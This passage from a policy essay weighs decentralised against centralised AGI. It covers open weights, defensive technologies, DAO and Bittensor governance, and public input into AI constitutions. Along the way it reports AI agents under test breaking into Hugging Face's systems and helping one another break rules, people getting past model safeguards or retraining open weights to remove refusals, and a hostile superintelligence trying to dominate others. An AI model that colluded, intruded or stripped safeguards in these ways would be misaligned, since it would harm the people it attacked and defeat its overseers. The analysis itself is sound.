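But actors are not independent. If all 1,000 ran the same model and a flaw in it made them all fail together, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%, but a catastrophe would involve all 1,000 systems at once. Many developers use similar data and build on one another's models, so the real chance is probably between 0.1% and the figure for independent actors. People also imitate one another, and Bostrom expects more of them to consider mass destruction once somebody has shown it is possible.

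The 1,000 actors also differ in capability. If only ten of them had a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one would fall back to about 1%. That is closer to the present situation, in which few organisations can train a frontier model. Those few may also be much more dangerous than the average hobbyist. Ten companies would be as dangerous as the 1,000 small actors if each had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year.

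The calculation also assumes there is no defence. If defenders stopped 99% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, 1,000 actors would be no more dangerous than ten actors facing no defence. If access widened to a million actors, defenders would have to stop 99.999% of such attempts to keep the danger at the same level.

Finally, the calculation includes only misuse and accidents. If limiting AGI to ten actors also made a permanent dictatorship more likely, that risk would have to be added to their 1%.

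### Why nobody can recall released weights

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is a clear example, because each download is a complete copy that works without the developer's help. If 100,000 people downloaded a dangerous model and 99.9% of them deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain. The people who kept them would probably include some with the worst intentions, and anyone who kept a copy could upload it again.

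A publisher that discovers a new danger in its open model can release a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can retrain a model to comply. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls the need for this extra training a "speed-bump".

A particular release may become less dangerous as defenders acquire better models. Many attackers also lack the hardware to run a large model, though falling prices may eventually change that. A developer who is unsure can wait six months before publishing a model, but cannot take it back once it is published. During the wait, researchers and small companies have to manage without it.

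Keeping weights private is not completely safe either, because a thief can make a copy that is just as hard to recall. Still, developers can give many people access to a model without releasing its weights. Naam told an interviewer in November 2026 that open weights add to the safety that competition between closed models already provides. Someone could accept his argument for competition and still want to keep the most dangerous weights private.

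### Defensive technologies

Buterin does not think that spreading AI is enough to make it safe. He complains that many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. Their approach might prevent the particular dictatorship they fear, but if attacking is easier than defending, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then keeping power permanently. He adds that they have no good answer to the danger that AI systems will disempower humans as a whole.

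With d/acc, he wants to make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. His model is Switzerland, where mountains that hinder invaders have helped a country with a weak central government to survive. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, names defensive technologies in four areas:

- **Physical:** infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, including satellite internet and tools for living self-sufficiently
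- **Biological:** air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitoring of wastewater for disease, cheap tests, and vaccines that people can make locally from open designs
- **Cyber:** secure chips in phones, operating systems that are harder to hack, and cryptography that lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity
- **Information:** prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users with different political views approve them

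None of these technologies has to be perfect to be useful. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect three others. If air filters halve that number and masks and testing halve it again, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Similarly, three independent layers of defence that each stop 80% of attacks together let through 0.2³, or 0.8%. However, an intelligent attacker looks for a weakness that all three layers share, so the real figure would be higher.

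Some technologies are also hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Bostrom supports a similar idea, differential technological development, but points out that it offers no lasting solution if a defence is much harder to develop than the corresponding weapon.

The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that d/acc depends on people building only technologies that meet its criteria, and on a culture that keeps approving of those who do. Incentives often shape culture, so that approval might not last. Social approval may also not sway a company that can make more money from a hacking tool than from an air filter.

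The criticism Buterin finds most compelling is that there may not be time to filter the world's air and rebuild its software if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. His first response is to suggest making users legally liable for harm done with AI, along with the companies that develop the systems or provide access to them, and perhaps anyone whose poorly protected equipment an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals, laboratories and computer companies a strong reason to improve their security.

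If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, though not consumer ones, could require new authorisation every week from three international bodies, any one of which could shut down all the chips by withholding it. The cut could give humanity time to prepare, but the power to impose it would be extraordinary and held by very few people, and Buterin wants it only as an emergency measure.

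Most of the technologies on Buterin's list would be useful whoever built AGI. They make wide access safer, which supports premise 4, but they don't require a decentralised AGI project. If defence is still weak when such a project nears success, his argument is a reason for it to wait.

### Wide access as a defence

Naam is more confident that wide access itself provides protection. He groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not with nuclear weapons. In the November interview he read from a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and demanded full control of the presses. Martin Luther's followers later used those presses to break the Church's monopoly. Naam thinks people in power often describe a technology as too dangerous for the public because it threatens them.

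Buterin rejects the comparison with earlier inventions because he sees AI as a new type of mind that could replace humans as the dominant species, much as humans overtook monkeys. Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's July essay, raised a related objection, asking people to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Variety protects people only if the technology helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

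Wide access to capable AI may eventually improve computer security. A hospital could use AI to search its own software for flaws, and once it repaired a flaw, attackers could no longer use it there. But according to the interview, Naam also expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders can deploy them. Suppose AI lets criminals exploit a newly discovered flaw within a day, while a hospital takes 30 days to test and install the repair. The hospital is exposed for 29 days even if it has the same AI as the criminals.

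Open weights add to this danger to the extent that they let attackers do things they couldn't do otherwise. According to the interview, many current attacks come from people who trick their way past the safeguards on closed commercial models, rather than from open models. That weakens the case for banning open models, but it doesn't show that releasing stronger ones would be safe, because a company can't repair the safeguards on published weights after an attack, as it can with a closed model.

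Defenders also have some time before open models catch up. If open models trail by three to six months in hacking, as they seem to in general ability, then by about March 2027 anyone could have the hacking abilities that OpenAI restricted in Astra. That might be long enough for a large software company to fix its most important products, but probably not for every hospital and water company that uses them to install the fixes.

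Biology is less favourable to defenders. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes longer to test, manufacture and distribute. Buterin hopes to make vaccines widely available within a month of an outbreak. Until that is possible, doctors with the same AI as a terrorist would still be at a disadvantage. Bostrom recommends restricting some equipment instead, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. That would help even if models were open, because making a pathogen requires physical materials.

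Naam also wants the AI community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". A model from one company might find a hidden flaw or dishonest behaviour in another's. This works best when the models make different mistakes, which they may not if they learned from the same text. Someone also has to act on the warning. An independent model could identify a dangerous open model the day after its release, but by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

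Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He deserves credit for giving a condition, but it is narrow. In Bostrom's examples, the danger comes from a person using a technology, and a model that helped someone start a deadly pandemic would not be acting by itself. The condition is also hard to test safely, since the clearest proof would be the disaster itself. A more useful standard would set in advance what result short of disaster, such as a certain amount of damage in a sealed test, would justify restricting access.

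### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, though OpenAI had not intended them to attack another company. The weights were private and the developer was one of the richest in the industry, so the attack is strong evidence that closed development can fail too. Keeping weights secret prevents outsiders from copying a model but does little to stop the model from doing harm through an internet connection.

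Many agents worked together. This affects the calculation with n actors, because one company can run thousands of agents. Reducing the number of developers from 1,000 to ten would not reduce the number of AI systems by the same proportion, and agents from the same developer are especially likely to share a flaw.

The attack also shows that agents can help each other break rules, which is a risk of relying on AI systems to check one another. It doesn't directly test Naam's proposal, because all these agents belonged to OpenAI and he wants rival developers' models to do the checking. A rival's model might have reported the attack, but only if someone had given it access to the agents' work, which companies are often reluctant to do.

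Supporters of closed development can point out that OpenAI still controlled the weights afterwards, so it could pause training and improve its security. If the model had already been public, OpenAI could have fixed only its own copies, while everyone else's continued to run. The attack therefore weakens the claim that a few large companies can prevent accidents, but not the claim that they can respond to them more easily.

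It also doesn't show what a government would do with similar agents. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible for a disaster with superintelligent AI. He adds that safety laws usually exempt them and the companies that work closely with them. Restricting the public's access to AI would leave this danger in place.

### One hostile system among many

Goertzel's answer to the danger of runaway AI relies on more than rival systems watching one another. He told Shapira that a decentralised network of superintelligences would probably become a "mindplex", a word the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invented for him. A mindplex is more unified than a human society but less so than a single mind. Goertzel expects AI systems to understand one another better than people do, because they could exchange parts of their minds directly, while humans have to put their thoughts into words.

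Co-operation among AI systems would not necessarily be good for humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face co-operated with one another. Goertzel accepts that a "malevolent mindplex" is possible, and that the outcome depends on whether its member systems care about people and other sentient beings. That in turn depends largely on how developers build in the systems' goals.

A mindplex would also be a poor source of the checks that Naam wants, because its members would be more likely than separate minds to make the same mistakes, like auditors who share all their notes. The more closely its members merged, the more it would resemble a singleton, the single unrivalled decision-maker that decentralisation is supposed to prevent. Goertzel sees this blurring of centralisation and decentralisation as an attraction.

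Shapira suggested to Goertzel that if there were many separate islands of superhuman intelligence, one would likely turn hostile and try to conquer the others, which would have to restrain it. Shapira thinks systems that become ever better at achieving their goals will eventually conflict, because they share the same world and cannot all get what they want. Goertzel called this way of looking at the universe "very childish and irrelevant". He doesn't expect a superintelligence to care much about accumulating resources or winning.

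He was less dismissive of the hostile island, though. He suspected that such a system was more likely to appear between AGI and superintelligence, the stage that worries him most, and said nobody could know what a society of superintelligences would be like. There might be no mindplex to restrain a hostile system before superintelligence arrives, so his most hopeful argument applies to the period that worries him less.

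Whether the other systems could restrain a hostile one depends partly on how fast each improves. Goertzel thinks a well-designed AGI would upgrade itself cautiously, much as a person would hesitate to operate on their own brain. A reckless system might not hesitate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally powerful systems, and the reckless one doubles its power every month while the others take two months. It would need about 20 months to become as powerful as the other 999 combined, because

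2^(t/2) = 999 when t ≈ 20.

That would give the others time to respond, if they noticed and agreed to act. But a hostile system could do enormous harm without overpowering all the others. In Bostrom's example of an easily made pathogen, five people working for a year could kill billions.

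## Who decides and who pays in a decentralised project

Voting on releases makes a network safer only if its members really hold the power to decide. Premise 3 therefore depends on institutions as well as technology. The people who build an AGI together must also govern and fund the project without a few insiders or funders taking it over.

Most attempts so far are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. The largest DAOs mainly run financial services, so they are an imperfect guide to an AGI project, but their detailed public records let researchers measure who decides.

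### Four voting rules

Most DAOs give each token one vote. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 times as much say as someone with 100, so the people with the most to lose from a bad decision have the most influence. This also lets anyone rich enough buy control.

Reputation voting awards votes for useful work and doesn't let members sell them. This prevents people from buying votes but favours early members. If everyone earns 100 votes a year, a member of ten years has ten times as many as a member of one year. A network can limit this advantage by removing, for example, 20% of each member's votes every year. Nobody could then get beyond 500, because at that level the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. Whoever judges which work is useful would still decide who gets votes.

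Quadratic voting gives each account the square root of its tokens in votes. An account with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes and one with 100 tokens has ten, so a hundredfold difference in wealth becomes a tenfold difference in votes. But suppose the owner of the 10,000 tokens divides them equally among 100 accounts:

100 × √100 = 1,000 votes.

An owner who put one token in each of 10,000 accounts would have 10,000 votes, the same number as under one token, one vote. The rule then limits only people who don't cheat, so it needs proof that each voter is a distinct person.

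That proof also has drawbacks. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs and found only two that verify identities. One of them, Goldfinch, lets anyone hold its tokens but requires an identity check before they can vote, and its members have registered only 0.43% of the tokens. The check may not be the only reason, because four DAOs that accept anonymous voters also have less than 2% registered. A central party has to carry out the checks, and it can exclude whole countries, such as Iran. An AGI project that excluded people this way would be deciding who can take part in a vote meant to represent humanity.

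The fourth option is to let members choose people to decide for them. Members can delegate their votes to someone else and take them back at any time, or they can elect a council for a fixed term. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each elect seven councillors for six months, each with one vote. A small council could act quickly in an emergency. But both DAOs hold their elections outside the blockchain, and the old council has to hand over the shared wallet itself. If it refused, the new council couldn't spend the money in it.

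### Concentration and turnout

In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest holders have more than half of the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had over 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations.

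These figures are for wallets, and one investor may own several. An exchange, a company where people trade tokens, may also hold the tokens of thousands of customers in a single wallet. The true concentration of ownership could therefore be higher or lower.

Low turnout makes control of a network cheap to buy. If only 6.3% of tokens take part in a vote, a little over 3% are enough to win. In a network whose tokens are worth $500 million, those tokens would cost about $16 million, though large purchases would raise the price and might prompt opponents to vote. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that directed part of its reserves to a vault the trader controlled.

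Some DAOs defend themselves through staking, which requires voters to lock up their tokens for a period. An attacker who harms the DAO is then stuck with tokens that lose value. Pahari and colleagues found no takeover of this kind in any DAO that uses staking. The defence would be weaker for AGI, because it relies on attackers wanting to make a profit. A government that wanted control of an AGI would accept losing $16 million to get it.

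Staking also concentrates voting power in new intermediaries. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many token holders prefer to hand their tokens to Convex, an intermediary that locks them up and gives the owners a substitute they can sell. Convex passes most of the profits on to the owners but keeps the votes. It controls 53% of the voting power in Curve and 46% in another DAO, Frax.

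Delegation should raise turnout, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) warns that it often makes voting power more unequal. Pahari and colleagues found one exception, the 0x Protocol, which lets members split their votes among several delegates. They recommend that other DAOs do the same and that exchanges pass votes back to their customers.

Voting power can be concentrated even when tokens are widely spread. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, argue that voters with closely aligned interests are a centralising force, and that measures of decentralisation should treat them as a bloc. In an AI network, 1,000 people who all rent out graphics cards might vote together for higher payments and against a pause. People who write proposals may also have extra influence. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes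 are linked to the proposer's own choice and to the order of the options.

Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could raise turnout by voting as each member instructs, but worry that people would lose control. This would be circular in an AGI project, because the system casting members' votes might be the one they were supposed to govern.

Still, large companies are hardly more democratic. Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a network in which ten people must agree would be an improvement, though far from the broad control that Goertzel wants.

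### Bittensor

Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. Bittensor is divided into subnets that each specialise in one task. There were 128 subnets in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). People called miners do the work and validators score it. Bittensor pays in newly created tokens, of which 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

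*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) provides the best measurements of who holds power in the Bittensor network. It covers 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets could form a majority. Many miners hold little stake, which raises these figures, but among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66%.

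Pay was also more closely tied to stake than to performance. The correlation between validators' stake and their rewards was mostly between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For miners, the correlation between rewards and the network's measure of trustworthiness was only 0.10 to 0.30. That measure is a rough guide to quality because it depends on validators' opinions, but the results suggest that buying tokens was a more reliable way to earn money than doing better work.

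Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so some of the inequality may fade with time. Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. A large holder could get round the cap by splitting its stake among more wallets, just as under quadratic voting. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so the current figures may differ. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, a competing decentralised AI company, which gives them a reason to find fault with Bittensor, but anyone can check the blockchain data.

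Bittensor's most important point of central control would remain even if its tokens had been distributed equally. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, one organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that approve transactions. Only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain. Co-founder Jacob Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027.

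Covenant AI left Bittensor in 2026, soon after its success with the 72-billion-parameter model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of exercising far more control than the network's image suggested. Covenant AI also claimed that its subnets had stopped receiving tokens. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. Bittensor's token fell by about 18% that day, which cut the value of everyone's pay, including that of miners uninvolved in the dispute.

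### SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

SingularityNET sold its first token, AGI, in 2017 and kept some to pay future developers. In 2024 it joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The partners said they would combine their research and products, build a decentralised AI system at scale and attract more investment in artificial general intelligence, according to ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. They also merged their tokens, letting holders exchange theirs for Fetch.ai's token, FET. A fourth project, CUDOS, joined later that year after its community voted in favour.

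The Alliance had a governing council and, according to CryptoRank, a company in Singapore with directors from the member organisations. On 9 October 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance with immediate effect. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that the foundation wanted to manage its own token independently. According to Forkast, Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai.

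A dispute over Ocean's token transfers followed. According to Unchained, Bubblemaps' analysis of blockchain records suggests that Ocean had converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorised transfers and offered a $250,000 reward for information. The records cannot establish whether Ocean had the right to move the tokens, and sending tokens to an exchange does not prove that anyone sold them.

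Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* lists a lawsuit between the two sides as still pending in a federal court in New York. The dispute also leaves unclear which decisions belong to the Alliance and which to the blockchain's voters, so a judge may have to settle who controls an organisation that was meant to have no central authority.

Ocean's departure shows that a member can leave, which is part of the case for decentralisation. But leaving didn't restore the earlier position, because holders had already exchanged 81% of Ocean's tokens for FET. Most of the former Ocean tokens had therefore become a stake in an alliance that Ocean's foundation had left.

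The remaining partners are building a new blockchain, the ASI chain, to run Goertzel's AI programs and handle payments between them. In 2026 he told Shapira that it would launch around the end of that year. Forkast reports that it is still open only to developers for testing. Bittensor's experience suggests that the ASI chain's independence will depend largely on who can upgrade its software, whatever voting rule it adopts.

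### OpenBGI and the example of OpenAI

Goertzel is also launching OpenBGI, short for Open Beneficial General Intelligence, because his work needs more compute and more people. It will have a for-profit body to sell AI services to businesses and a non-profit body to protect the public benefit. Each will have its own money and staff, and he hopes the agreements between them will stop anyone from crushing the non-profit once AGI exists. He told Shapira that OpenAI should have been set up this way.

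OpenAI's history explains the concern. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept legal control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit could still appoint the company's directors but owned only about 26% of the company.

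OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without its staff and its investor's computers. OpenBGI's agreements could fail in the same way. A useful test is whether the non-profit could refuse a request from the for-profit body and still pay its employees and run its models a year later.

The non-profit's voting share can also shrink gradually. Suppose it starts with 51% of the votes, and the for-profit company issues new shares to investors, who receive 20% of the enlarged company. The non-profit's share falls to 0.8 × 51%, or about 41%, and after a second such round to 33%. A special share with a permanent veto would let the non-profit block certain decisions, such as the release of an AGI, even as its voting share fell, but investors might pay less for shares in a company with such a veto.

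OpenBGI has one protection that OpenAI lacked, because Goertzel wants all its work to be based on open-source code. If the for-profit body broke away, the non-profit could continue with the same software, though perhaps without enough compute. But OpenBGI would probably be the biggest user of SingularityNET's network, and Goertzel is central to both organisations. If he left or the two disagreed, it is unclear who could keep them working together.

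### What each kind of funder gets

A decentralised project can raise money or computing power in several ways, and each gives the payer a different kind of influence.

| Source | Power it gives the payer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token sales | Votes, if the tokens carry them, and the power to depress the price by selling | Income depends on the mood of investors |
| Subscriptions | The power to cancel; large customers can demand changes | The project has to build what customers will pay for |
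| Donated computing | The power to withdraw machines, which is small if there are many donors | Donors rarely have enough suitable chips |
| Public grants | Conditions on the work and the power not to renew | A change of government can end the money |
| Company sponsorship | Influence over priorities, often through staff who work on the project | Sponsors may withdraw support from work that threatens their business |

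Token sales are the fastest way to raise money from strangers. Balietti and colleagues describe how thousands of people gave ConstitutionDAO over $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. When the bid failed, the software refunded them. But an AGI project would need far more money for far longer. Renting machines for a single frontier-sized training run over the internet would cost an estimated $1.6 billion. When Shapira interviewed Goertzel, all ASI tokens together were worth $541 million, about a third of that. Selling a large share of them would also lower their price.

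Bittensor pays its contributors in newly created tokens, so it doesn't need a single large sale. In effect, existing holders pay, because each new token reduces their share of the total. This can continue only while enough people want to hold the token.

Subscriptions give power to users, who are closer to the public than investors are. Goertzel suggests that professionals might pay $500 a month for an OpenBGI assistant, which the system would convert into ASI tokens behind the scenes. At that price, about 267,000 people would have to subscribe for a year to raise $1.6 billion, even if every dollar went on compute. Companies such as OpenAI have many more customers than that, but OpenBGI would have to win its subscribers from them.

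Donated computing spreads power most widely, because no single donor matters much. Public grants could supply larger sums, but a government that funded most of a project would have much of the power that decentralisation is meant to deny it. Li and colleagues call for governments to fund open models and data as an alternative to those that companies control. They also suggest data co-operatives, whose members would pool their data, decide together how developers may use it and be paid for its use. A co-operative of hospitals, for example, could refuse to let a developer train on its records for advertising.

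A project is safer with several funders than with any one of them alone. If five funders each provide 20% of its income, it can lose one and cut its spending by a fifth. If one funder provides 80%, the project will find it hard to resist that funder's threats to leave, whatever the voting rules are. A project could limit each funder's share and keep a year's spending in reserve, although it is hard to keep turning away money when competitors are spending billions.

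### Linux and its sponsors

Goertzel hopes to attract volunteers as Linux did, but Linux has not relied mainly on volunteers for many years. Companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat employ most of the programmers who write its core, and companies also fund the Linux Foundation, which pays Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

No sponsor has taken over Linux. Many companies, including fierce competitors, depend on it, and none writes more than a modest share of the code. The licence makes it hard for one company to turn Linux into a private product, and if the maintainers favoured a sponsor too openly, the others could start a rival version.

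Linux is not fully independent of governments. In October 2024 its leaders removed about a dozen Russians from the official list of maintainers, citing legal compliance, and Torvalds defended the decision. They could still copy the code, but they lost their formal role in the main version. A decentralised AGI project with leaders or sponsors in the United States would face the same legal pressure.

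Linux therefore supports part of premise 3. An open community can take a lot of corporate money and stay independent if it has many sponsors and a product that anyone can copy. Sponsors pay for Linux because they all need an operating system and make their money from something else, but an AGI could be the product they want to sell, so each would have a reason to keep its best work private. A sponsor that supplied most of the compute could also stop a training run within a day, while a programmer who loses a sponsor can keep writing code on a laptop.

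### Advocates with tokens and shares

Many advocates of decentralised or open AI hold tokens or shares in the projects they promote. Goertzel's SingularityNET kept tokens from its 2017 sale, and Buterin owns a large amount of Ethereum's currency. Zuckerberg is Meta's largest individual shareholder, and the companies that report record-breaking decentralised training runs want to attract investors and contributors.

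These interests don't show that the advocates are wrong or insincere. Goertzel was arguing for decentralised AI in the 1990s, long before he had a token to sell. People tend to invest in projects they believe in, so the belief may have come before the investment. The heads of closed AI companies have at least as much money at stake when they warn that open models are dangerous.

Tokens create a temptation to hype a project, because holders can trade them years before the project works and profit from an exciting announcement even if no AGI ever follows. When Shapira joked that the Alliance had gone from AGI to ASI in its choice of names, Goertzel replied that "hype goes faster than technology". A holder's claims about test scores or the number of contributors deserve an independent check, which open weights and public records often make possible. Nobody can check a forecast of when AGI will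 arrive in the same way, so the forecaster's financial interest matters more.

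## What benefit to humans and other sentient beings requires

A network could have fair votes, independent funders and plenty of computers, and still build an AGI that treats people or animals badly. Premise 5 is that, under stated conditions, decentralised AGI would benefit humans and other sentient beings. It combines three claims:

1. Goals are better when many people help to choose them.
2. An AGI that starts with good goals will keep them.
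3. Those goals will protect beings who took no part in choosing them.

Any of these could be true without the others. An AGI could keep the goals it was given even if its makers chose them badly, and goals that suit every voter could be terrible for animals such as pigs.

### Goertzel's theory of moral growth

Goertzel's hypothesis that a democratic, decentralised network favours ethical AGI draws on a theory of moral development he developed with Stephan Bugaj. As Goertzel summarises it, humans and machines can pass through four stages. A pre-ethical mind feels empathy only occasionally. A conventional mind understands the golden rule and compares its conduct with other people's. A mature mind uses reason to organise its principles into a coherent system and extends empathy to those unlike itself. A reflective mind questions even its deepest beliefs and has compassion for all sentient beings.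 He thinks few humans come close to the last stage and that AGIs could eventually surpass us.

Goertzel thinks a mind needs room to experiment to get that far, so he expects more of a network than of a company or army. This is plausible, but ownership may not be what matters. A university could give an AGI room to reflect, while a network that pays for popular services could reward its AGI for flattering customers. Testing this properly would require raising similar AGIs in both settings and comparing their conduct, which nobody can do yet. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public helped write the rules for an ordinary language model.

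### When the public writes the rules

These experiments mostly build on Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a written list of principles. The model first revises its own answers to fit these principles and learns from the revisions. Then an AI judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Because the principles are in plain language, people who can't program can propose and criticise them.

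In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements online and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and suggestions they thought they couldn't implement through training.

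A simple majority vote would have let a large group outvote a small one. The researchers instead sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions, and scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 50% of B agree with a statement. About 80% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.475. That is below the researchers' cut-off of about 0.72, so the statement would fail. A statement that 86% of each group supported would pass.

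They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models at the time, keeping the rest of the training identical. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities.

The two models were equally good at mathematics and academic questions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but scored Anthropic's slightly higher on harmlessness. The difference was only just statistically significant and corresponded to raters preferring Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

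Ordinary people can therefore write principles that produce a usable and somewhat less biased model. That is encouraging for the first claim, but the experiment wasn't decentralised. Researchers at Anthropic and a non-profit partner chose the method, merged and reworded the statements, and trained both models. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

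### What followed

Later projects consulted more varied groups, but the companies still made the final decisions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several questions on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of an AI that applied the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models.

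People agreed with the AI about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements and rejected or postponed others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because the AI had already learned from other data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement.

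Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a Californian judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that its authority does not come from the people it affects. An article in Lawfare left open whether outside reviewers would ever gain real power to amend the constitution.

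*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", in which the lowest rungs are for show, the middle ones let people advise, and only the top ones give them power. OpenAI's study belongs on the middle rungs. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for something nearer the top, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

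A decentralised project could give such an assembly real authority, but it would need to consult people more than once. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. They also had trouble reaching people with poor access to technology, which can skew the results.

### People who still disagree

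A model can't follow everyone's wishes, because some of them conflict. When OpenAI's researchers asked how a chatbot should answer a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 such criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the short one keeps up to four compatible criteria for each question and, they acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views. To test both versions, they asked 982 people to rank new answers. In individual comparisons, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The short version did about as well as the full one, so a project that looked only at accuracy would have little reason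 to keep the minority's criteria.

Beltoft and colleagues propose recording the minority's view in the constitution itself. Each rule would have one of three labels:

- Settled, if nobody still has a serious objection after discussion.
- Contested, if informed people still disagree because of their values and the disagreement follows a social group. The constitution would then include the minority's wording, with the same standing as the majority's.
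- Underdetermined, if the answer should depend on where people use the model, for example because countries' laws conflict.

On a contested question, a model could present several reasonable views, follow the majority's rule unless a community chooses another, or refer the matter to a person. The record would also expose unfairness, because anyone could see if the same group lost in every revision.

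The models might still have trouble learning the minority's rules. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that many training methods learn different groups' preferences poorly because the answers people choose between are too similar. If all four answers are polite and cautious, someone who wants a blunt one can't show that preference.

Sabotage is also a risk. In a computer simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens had bad intentions, as long as 75% of the seats on the deciding committee went to people acting in good faith. A project that sells votes can't guarantee this, because a hostile buyer could acquire more than a quarter of the votes. Even a project that doesn't sell votes has to start with rules that somebody chose before anyone could vote on them.

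### Goertzel's recipe for a compassionate AGI

Goertzel compares making an AGI compassionate to bringing up a child. He gave Shapira a recipe with three main parts:

1. Build a system with motivation at its core, and equip it to understand itself and others. Adding a few goals to a program that predicts the next word isn't enough.
2. Make compassion and benefit to others one of its top-level goals.
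3. Raise it by working with it on useful projects as it matures.

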